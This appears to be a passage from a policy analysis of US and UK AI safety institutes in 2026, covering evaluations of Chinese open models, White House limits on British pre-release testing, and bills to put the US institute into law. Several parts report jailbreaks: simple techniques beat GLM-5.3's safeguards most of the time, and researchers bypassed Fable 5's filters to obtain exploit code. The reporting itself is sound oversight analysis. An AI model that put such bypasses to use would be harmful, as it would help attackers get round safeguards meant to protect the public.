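In the safeguard comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai's own service might use, and warned that tests of that service might give different results. This is the right method for judging misuse, because a criminal can also download the model and will not install filters. It is less fair as advice to a company that wants to compare Z.ai's service with an American one.

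The report also includes Z.ai's stock market value, which rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in about six months, and its revenue, which had doubled every year since 2022. These figures might help Washington judge whether Z.ai can afford to keep up, but they don't show whether the model is dangerous.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI assessed its hacking skill on September 17 and found it the most capable open model in that field, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on, a comparison in which Anthropic has an obvious interest. It is useful for a public body to test the same model because nobody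 should have to rely on a competitor's word.

Other testers' findings broadly support CAISI's assessment of the danger. UK AISI matched GLM-5.2's performance on short hacking tasks to that of Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had also chosen for comparison. Japan's institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models.

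There is little sign that CAISI invented or exaggerated the risks, and its partnership with Britain may also have kept promotion out of some of the work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) sticks to what the model can do in an attack and does not mention price, downloads or share values. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of a target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. It did, however, complete the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts. The assessment also lists ways a real network would be harder to attack.

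### American models get less publicity

The choice of what to publish can also be biased, and CAISI's recent record is lopsided. NIST's news pages since June 2025 include reports on DeepSeek's 2025 models, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. All six reports are about Chinese models. In late 2024, under its earlier name and mandate, CAISI published pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, conducted jointly with Britain.

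Part of the difference has practical causes unrelated to favouritism. Trump's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and most of the leading ones are open, so CAISI can test them without the developers' cooperation. American developers receive their results in confidence, and might stop sharing unreleased models if CAISI published every flaw it found. A private warning can also protect the public better than a published report if the developer fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it.

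The reports also include American models as a baseline for comparison, and on hacking these come out as the more dangerous models. CAISI tested several of them with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and published the scores. The GLM-5.2 report shows that the models that could do the most damage in the wrong hands are American.

But it is easier on a developer to have its model used for comparison than to have it be the subject of an evaluation. CAISI has not published a list of one American model's failures with a headline about its shortcomings. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, yet it has published findings about attacks by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that were probably unwelcome to both companies. Confidentiality therefore can't be the whole explanation. The promotional mandate is a plausible part of it, though orders from higher up in government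 may matter as much. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites the V4 evaluation alongside a Wall Street Journal story about the White House reining in the testing unit.

CAISI could easily give outsiders a better test of its neutrality. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the comparison models in the 2025 DeepSeek report, is open, so CAISI needs no company's permission to run it or publish the findings. It could put the newest American open model through every test it ran on GLM-5.2 and publish the results on a separate page, including how many exploit tasks the model refuses and what happens when its safeguards are removed.

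## Whether assessing AI requires national capability

The most capable AI models are closed, and nearly all of them belong to American companies, so other governments need the companies' consent to test them and, in practice, the US government's too. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Supporters of sovereign capability can cite this as proof that a country must build AI to be able to assess it. Whether they are right depends on which of UK AISI's testing needs a British model would have met.

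### What a tester needs

Access to an AI model has several levels. An ordinary customer sends questions to a model with the developer's safeguards in place. A trusted tester may get a version without some of those safeguards, to find out what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. A tester with the weights can also study the model's inner workings and retrain it.

An ordinary account can be nearly useless for measuring a model's dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company's Fable 5 model handles requests about hacking. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each request and block any that look dangerous, along with many that are probably harmless. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anyone who tried to measure Fable 5's hacking skill through an ordinary account would often be measuring Opus 4.8.

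A tester's other needs depend less on who owns the models. Staff must have experience of advanced AI, but Britain hired people who had gained it in private companies. Computing power matters most for open models, which testers have to run themselves. A closed model runs on its developer's machines, and using it can be cheap. UK AISI recorded a cost of $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5. At that rate, running 80 hacking tests ten times each would cost $10,000, though harder tasks would cost more. Legal powers require a legislature willing to pass a law and a market that developers don't want to lose.

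Access is different, because a developer's home government can tell it whom to deal with.

### First look for Washington

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting out the White House's claim to see models first. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes as longer than a product cycle.

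The order doesn't mention foreign institutes. UK AISI would most naturally count as a trusted partner, and might then have to wait up to a month while American agencies went first. If the developer wanted to release the model soon afterwards, British testers would have little time to examine it.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress, and that the courts would block an attempt. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to hold back two models that Anthropic had already released.

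Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on June 9. It also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The export controls of June 12 required the company to block foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The rule would presumably have covered British government testers.

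The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only for a set of American organisations.

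A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the administration was mostly pursuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of Trump, allows in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate. It objects more to the secrecy and the lack of rules. It adds that in early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for and declined to publish it.

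OpenAI was more accommodating. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's hope that such a process would not become "the long-term default". After that summer, any American developer had good reason to doubt that White House requests were purely voluntary.

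### The interruption in September

Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to UK AISI. Three more models became part of the dispute later that month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for selected US organisations |
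| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tests the same week |
| September 22 | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 24 | Politico reports the White House's request to both companies |
| September 25 | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| October 11 | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |
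| October 12 | The UK government announces that UK AISI is evaluating the latest models |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the Telegraph's report. The day after that report, the Cabinet Office referred only to "the latest generation" of models, so access to Mythos 5.1 may have returned later than access to the others, or not at all.

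It is also unclear when the White House first asked. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, which would date the instruction to the start of September or earlier. Yet UK AISI was testing OpenAI's Astra that same week. US agencies may have already finished with Astra, or Anthropic may simply have been careful after its experience in June.

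The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays two reasons that a senior official gave Politico. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and it felt entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

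The security reason makes some sense for Mythos 5.1, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems, and even friendly countries spy on each other. The reason makes much less sense for Opus 5.5, because keeping a model from British testers protects very little once it is on sale.

British ministers said little in public. The Cabinet Office told reporters in early September that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies. Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the Financial Times' story on Mythos 5.1 had by then prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied Washington privately, and Butcher credits that lobbying with restoring access.

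In the meantime, UK AISI could not find out what Mythos 5.1 would do for a user with relaxed safeguards. It could have opened an ordinary account for Fable 5.1, but if the filters worked as Fable 5's had, they would have spoiled any test of its hacking ability. It could examine the September 22 models only after launch, too late for the developers to fix a flaw before the public got them. It also had no findings of its own on these models to give the National Cyber Security Centre in advance.

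### Money and staff

Britain lost access even though its institute is much larger than the American one. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. UK AISI's £66 million is about $90 million, so the share is closer to one-ninth. The Korean news report comparing four countries' institutes put the American budget at nearly one-fifth of the British one, or roughly $17 million, perhaps because it counted money beyond the yearly allocation.

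The $55 million that some reports cite as CAISI's funding is probably NIST's total for AI research and measurement, which includes CAISI's $10 million. If CAISI received all $55 million, it would have $1.6 million for each of its 34 staff, which is hard to believe.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $90 million) | $10 million |
| Staff | About 200, over 100 of them technical | 34, with 80 planned |
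| Budget per member of staff | About $450,000 | About $290,000 |
| Legal power to see models | None | None of its own, but its parent department administers export controls |

These figures understate what the American government can do. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy help with testing, using their own staff and computers, which CAISI's budget does not cover. In June Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important models, technical staff to work with government testers and a "significant compute allocation". Some of Britain's capacity is also outside UK AISI's budget, including the public computing programme to which the institute has priority access.

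Still, the comparison suggests that building models does not necessarily give a country the capacity to assess them. The United States has most of the world's leading developers, but its institute is very small and has gone months without a permanent director. Bloomberg describes Britain's institute as the best-funded government body of its kind in the world, though Britain has no frontier developer of its own. In September, American ownership of the companies did give the US government control over who else could see the models.

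### Would a British model have helped?

A British frontier model would not have shown what Mythos 5.1 could do. It might have given ministers bargaining power, since the US government would presumably want to test a powerful British model and the UK could have asked to test American models in return. British agencies could also have kept using such a model for cyber defence if the US government had cut off all foreign users, as it did in June. That continued access is a good reason to want sovereign capability, but it does little to help with testing AI.

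It would also be expensive. South Korea's planned model will cost about $3.5 billion, nearly forty times UK AISI's yearly budget. Britain's sovereign AI programmes don't include such a model.

Hosting a leading laboratory doesn't seem to guarantee Britain access to its models either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Butcher includes DeepMind's models among those to which the White House restored access, although the first reports of the request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Butcher is right, the White House could keep British officials from testing DeepMind's models.

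### A legal right of access

The European Union has given its AI Office the power that UK AISI lacks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the office. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, and if those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's usual interface or by other means, including access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

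A British copy of the AI Act would have helped only partly in September. The Act covers models that a developer places on the European market and exempts research and testing before that point, so it doesn't guarantee a test before release. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Act probably didn't cover it.

There may be a way round this, because eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 was generally available, and an official with the right to evaluate it could argue that a proper evaluation meant seeing it without its safeguards. The company could dispute this, and the legal argument could probably last more than 40 days.

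Parliament could go further than the EU and make a British test a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. A developer that did as the White House asked would then have to delay its British launch. Such a law might well have worked in September, because a legal duty to Britain gives a company a good reason to turn down a request from Washington. It would not have worked against export controls like those of June, because an American company that could not obey both governments would almost certainly obey its own, and British customers would go without the model.

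Narayan promised on October 12 to "legislate wherever necessary". None of the measures the Cabinet Office announced that day would give UK AISI a right to see a model.

### Testing together

British and American testers already work together, most recently on Kimi K3 in July 2026. If UK AISI's staff took part in the American review of each new model, the US government would still get its first look and Britain would not have to wait for the review to end. CAISSI would also benefit, because UK AISI's technical staff is about three times the size of CAISSI's entire staff.

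An arrangement like this would have solved nearly the whole problem in September, but it depends on American consent, which Britain lacked. If an agreement had been signed beforehand, the US government could still have refused, though doing so would have been more embarrassing.

A more modest version would have US agencies send Britain their results. In September, the National Cyber Security Centre could have used those results to work out what sort of attacks to prepare for. But Britain would have had to trust the tests without verifying them. CAISI's mandate also doesn't require it to examine loss of control, a focus of much of UK AISI's recent work.

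Better methods of AI verification would reduce the need for trust. The Cabinet Office describes verification as an emerging field that helps check claims about how developers have built, tested and assessed their systems. With reliable methods, one government could confirm that another had tested a model properly without repeating every test. The field was too young to help in September, and the government has yet to say how it will support British work on it.

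### Open models

UK AISI could go on testing open models throughout September, but the results would have revealed little about Mythos 5.1.

Such tests do help to estimate how much time to prepare was lost to the interruption. If open models keep trailing closed ones in hacking skill by the four to seven months that UK AISI measured, an open model as good as Mythos 5.1 should appear between January and April 2027. A government that gets access to the closed model 40 days late loses between a fifth and a third of its time to prepare.

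### Being worth having

A foreign tester with no legal powers has to be useful enough that developers want it to see their models. UK AISI was already that useful, but its reputation did not prevent the interruption in access. Its skill may have helped restore access. OpenAI submitted Astra in early September without any legal duty, which suggests that the company valued the tests. The UK government says that access returned after work with both developers and the US government.

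Other explanations are at least as good. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was becoming more open to international work on AI safety. On October 9, two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Britain may therefore have benefited from a change of attitude in Washington that had little to do with the quality of British testers.

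Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain, which is not one of the two AI superpowers, could act as an honest broker on difficult technical questions. As well as verification, they suggest researching ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, in partnership with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

UK AISI could have continued such research throughout September, because the work doesn't need unreleased models. If other countries came to rely on the results, Washington would also have more to lose by shutting the institute out. But a method for tracing agents is mostly useful after an agent has acted, and ministers could not have used it to learn what Mythos 5.1 could do.

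## Who should be able to change the mandate

Neither Parliament nor Congress has passed a law that sets out what its country's AI safety institute is for. Ministers and officials have therefore been free to change both mandates. Rewriting the text is the most visible way to do it, but they can also rename the institute, replace its director, change whom it reports to, set its budget or decide what it may publish. In 2026 the Trump administration used most of these methods on the American institute without altering any of its six listed tasks.

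### The American institute in 2026

In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI, as the institute was called until the autumn, but he lost the job within days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's account that officials acted once they realised where he had worked. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports a less specific explanation from the Commerce Department, which said it decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through onboarding.

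It is reasonable to object to a recent employee of a developer running the body that tests that developer's models. The objection applies to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic, but none of these accounts mentions OpenAI as a problem. The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

In May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had also been updated (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Commerce Department then removed the section about the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

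In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out Trump's executive order on testing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration was increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry justifies withholding some details, but it is a weak reason to withhold whole reports, since an evaluator can publish its general findings and leave out anything an attacker could use.

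The order also gave some of the most important new work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop classified tests of hacking ability, according to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's existing work. On June 30, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that its reports help American researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

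Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

In August, five Democratic senators asked for the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick and asked him to explain the two directors' departures, the deleted web page and the blocked reports by September 1. Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, although the Commerce Department called Fall's departure a resignation.

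Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. ABC News made a broader claim in November, that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July and another in September, so it never stopped publishing entirely. Selective publication is still dangerous, because whoever controls it can choose which findings the public sees.

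The administration made its next change through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and leading AI companies signed on September 29. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The Accord does not change CAISI's mandate, but it gives part of the job of checking AI companies to auditors those companies hire.

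Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is one of its four leaders. The force has no statutory authority either, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

On October 12, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials from the institute, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Two former officials told ABC News in November that the new reporting line was informal. A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost his job. If so, the White House had partly controlled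 the institute since the spring, but the public did not learn of it until the autumn.

### Politicised findings, or more influence?

Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes nonpartisan experts can make policy on such powerful technology in the public interest. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests already undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

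Others reply that officials close to the president get more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June support the point about attention. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models a few days before the government forced them offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' capabilities. But Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A White House official gave a similar reason for the October move, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

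Kratsios told lawmakers that the institute would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, but in November its yearly allocation was still $10 million. Transformer puts the institute's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Congress decides on the allocation, so White House support could help only if the White House asks Congress for more money.

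No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. The critics' best evidence is Cairncross's record of restricting information. He helped to stop the reports in June, and his office made the September request that cut British testers off from new models. Institute staff now answer partly to him, so he has more say over who learns the results, though the tests may be as rigorous as ever.

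Advising the president and informing the public are separate jobs, though. An institute could do the advising from inside the White House and still keep control of how it informs the public.

### Britain's institute moves to the centre

UK AISI also moved closer to its head of government in 2026. Since Andy Burnham broke up its host department in July, the institute has been part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. It is not part of the AI Taskforce that Burnham created at the same time.

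The government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair in September. She was already advising the Prime Minister when the institute was in its old department, so it had direct access to Downing Street even then.

Parliament didn't vote on any of this. The institute has no statutory basis, so a prime minister can move, rename or close it without a vote, and MPs can only ask questions afterwards.

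Burnham's government at least announced the transfer publicly, while Americans learned of their government's transfer from anonymous officials. UK AISI has also kept publishing so far, despite being close to power. Since July it has reported on an accident in its own testing, and its directors' warning to Burnham became public within a day.

But Burnham had good reason to welcome that warning, because it supported his campaign for an international agreement on AI. It would be a harder test of the institute's independence if the institute found a serious flaw in a product from a company that the government's Sovereign AI fund had backed. Narayan, the AI minister, speaks for both the institute and the fund, and no law would oblige him to let the institute publish the finding.

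### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the American institute a statutory basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. In June, the House Science Committee took up the version in its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). In the Senate, the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell lead the sponsors of S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

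The table sorts the main activities in these two bills by aim. The House column includes three amendments that the House Science Committee adopted and listed in its *Full Committee Markup*.

| | H.R. 9363 (House) | S. 3952 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Support standards for reliable, robust and understandable AI; ensure standards for AI agents; assess trends in AI research that AI carries out itself | Test and catalogue ways to measure reliability and accuracy; work with industry on reliability; help people detect and label AI-made content |
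| Security | Test models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; protect them from theft, tampering and jailbreaks; look for malign foreign activity | Support red-teaming; study safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons; write a toolkit for cyber incidents; examine weak points in chip supply |
| Competitiveness | Support American leadership in AI; compare American systems with adversaries'; measure risks to economic security | Speed up national standards in fields such as farming and health care; list jobs that need AI training; identify techniques that promote AI development |
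| Powers | Voluntary agreements only; no power to regulate or enforce | Voluntary information only; no new enforcement power |
| Funding | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | No sum in the section on the institute |
| Status | Approved in committee, 29–0, in June | Introduced in February; still in committee in early September |

The two bills would create rather different bodies. Obernolte's would be close to the existing institute, with its tests of American and foreign models. Young and Cantwell's would have the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary good practice, and testing models would be one of its seventeen functions. Neither bill includes Lutnick's instruction to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

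Both sponsors leave out harm to society, apart from a few items such as labelling AI-made content. The word "safety" does not appear in Obernolte's substitute text. It did appear in a 2024 House bill for a similar centre, which aimed at American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The committee's amendments in June restored part of the safety aim under other names, such as assessing AI that does its own research, which bears directly on loss of control. The sponsor of an amendment to add child safety assessments withdrew it.

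A third proposal, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), is a large package from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. House leaders sent it to seven committees. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on April 27, and it was still pending in early September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports the package, reports that it would put CAISI into law with $10 million, the amount CAISI already receives. The group's president, Brad Carson, wants any national framework to start with mandatory testing.

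Obernolte said the institute needs close to $100 million a year and drafted an amendment for that amount, but then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure, according to Roll Call.

A fourth text, the draft Great American AI Act, would give the institute influence over companies by having it certify the auditors they use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire these licensed auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies also hire auditors under the September Accord, but as a voluntary commitment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override several state laws on AI developers, and Transformer reports that this prospect had almost ended its chances in the current Congress.

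Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Would a law have changed 2026?

H.R. 9363 has gone furthest, so it is worth asking how much of what happened in 2026 it would have prevented.

| Event in 2026 | What H.R. 9363 provides | Would it have prevented the event? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns lost his job after four days | The Commerce Department appoints a qualified director, with no fixed term | No |
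| Officials restricted public reports | The director may publish evaluations | Only if the director insisted and kept the job |
| Other agencies got the new classified hacking tests | The institute may run classified tests of its own | No, but the institute would have had a firmer claim to the work |
| The institute got a new name | The law fixes the name | Yes, at least for the official name |
| Staff began reporting to the White House | The institute belongs to NIST; its director may advise White House bodies directly | Probably not |
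| The allocation stayed at $10 million | Congress may provide $20 million a year | No, because Congress would still have to vote the money |

Apart from the name, which matters least, the bill would have prevented very little. (Its drafters had trouble with the name too: they call the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, then use its old name in the table of contents.)

The bill has a sensible answer to the argument about closeness to the White House. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, but the institute would stay in NIST and follow its rules for reviewing publications. The president's staff would get the advice they want without managing the testers. However, the bill does not protect a director who publishes something the president dislikes.

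Obernolte would also require the commerce secretary to report to Congress every year on the institute's budget, goals and staff shortages. When Khanna wanted much less information than that, he had to request it in a letter, which Lutnick could ignore.

The bills would protect companies more than the public. Under H.R. 9363, the institute would need a company's consent to publish information the company had shared, and no government could use that information to regulate the related activity. This should encourage developers to cooperate, but it also means that a developer could tell the institute about a dangerous flaw knowing that regulators could not act on that information. S. 3952 goes further in one respect, because only the institute and the company could see material the company considered confidential. Read literally, that would keep such material from the NSA, which helps the institute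 with its tests.

### Law or ministerial discretion

The strongest argument for a statute is that it lasts. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and Lutnick could replace the institute's mandate with a press statement. If Congress had passed the 2024 House bill, Lutnick would have had to keep a body whose legal purpose included safety, or ask Congress to change that purpose. Stability would also help with recruitment, since a researcher may hesitate to leave a well-paid job for an institute that could disappear. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues for a permanent, properly funded body partly because of the need for "sustained, independent technical assessments".

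Obernolte's bill offers only some of that permanence because it would expire after five years. If Trump signed it this month, the institute would need a new law by December 2031. An expiry date is useful in a field that changes so quickly because it forces Congress to review the mandate, but it also lets opponents close the institute by doing nothing.

A statutory basis doesn't guarantee resources, either. South Korea's institute has one, but far fewer testers than Britain's, which has none.

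Ministers usually can't create legal powers on their own. A government needs legislation to compel a developer to submit a model for testing, as the European Union has. The American bills would write the institute into law without giving it this power. Britain's proposed Frontier AI Bill would have made evaluations compulsory, which would have changed the institute's position much more than a law that only confirmed its existence.

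The case for discretion is that AI changes faster than legislatures act. Young introduced his bill on February 26, and in early September PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed it as only introduced. The Hugging Face hack and the export controls on Anthropic's models both came in between. Flexibility has been useful at UK AISI. After a minister told its managers to concentrate on security, they made loss of control their largest subject without waiting for Parliament. A law that listed only hostile uses of AI could have stopped them.

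Governments can use this flexibility to narrow an institute's work as well as to expand it. It let Kyle drop bias from the British institute's remit with a speech and a letter, and it let American officials halt reports without explaining why to Congress.

A law can still leave room for new risks. H.R. 9363 requires the institute to measure AI risks "including" those to national and economic security, so a future director could add others, even bias. The director would also define which AI systems the institute covers and update that definition. But such loose wording does little to constrain the mandate. A commerce secretary who wanted more promotion of American firms could cite the same bill's duty to support American leadership.

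It is probably best to protect the institute's independence in law and let ministers decide which risks it covers. Legislation could give the director a fixed term and the right to publish findings, except for dangerous details, trade secrets and flaws that a developer needs time to fix. Ministers could still add or remove risks, but they would have to announce each change and give the legislature their reasons. The drawbacks are that a government could be unable to replace a poor director for several years, and some developers might share less with an institute that ministers could not keep quiet. The limits on publication would meet much of the developers' concern, and losing some cooperation may be worthwhile if the public has more reason to trust the findings.

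Britain could do most of this in a short bill, since UK AISI already has staff and money and regularly publishes its work. The United States would need to amend H.R. 9363 to protect the director from dismissal without good cause and to make publication the default instead of an option. Without those changes, a president could comply fully with the bill and still repeat most of what happened in 2026.
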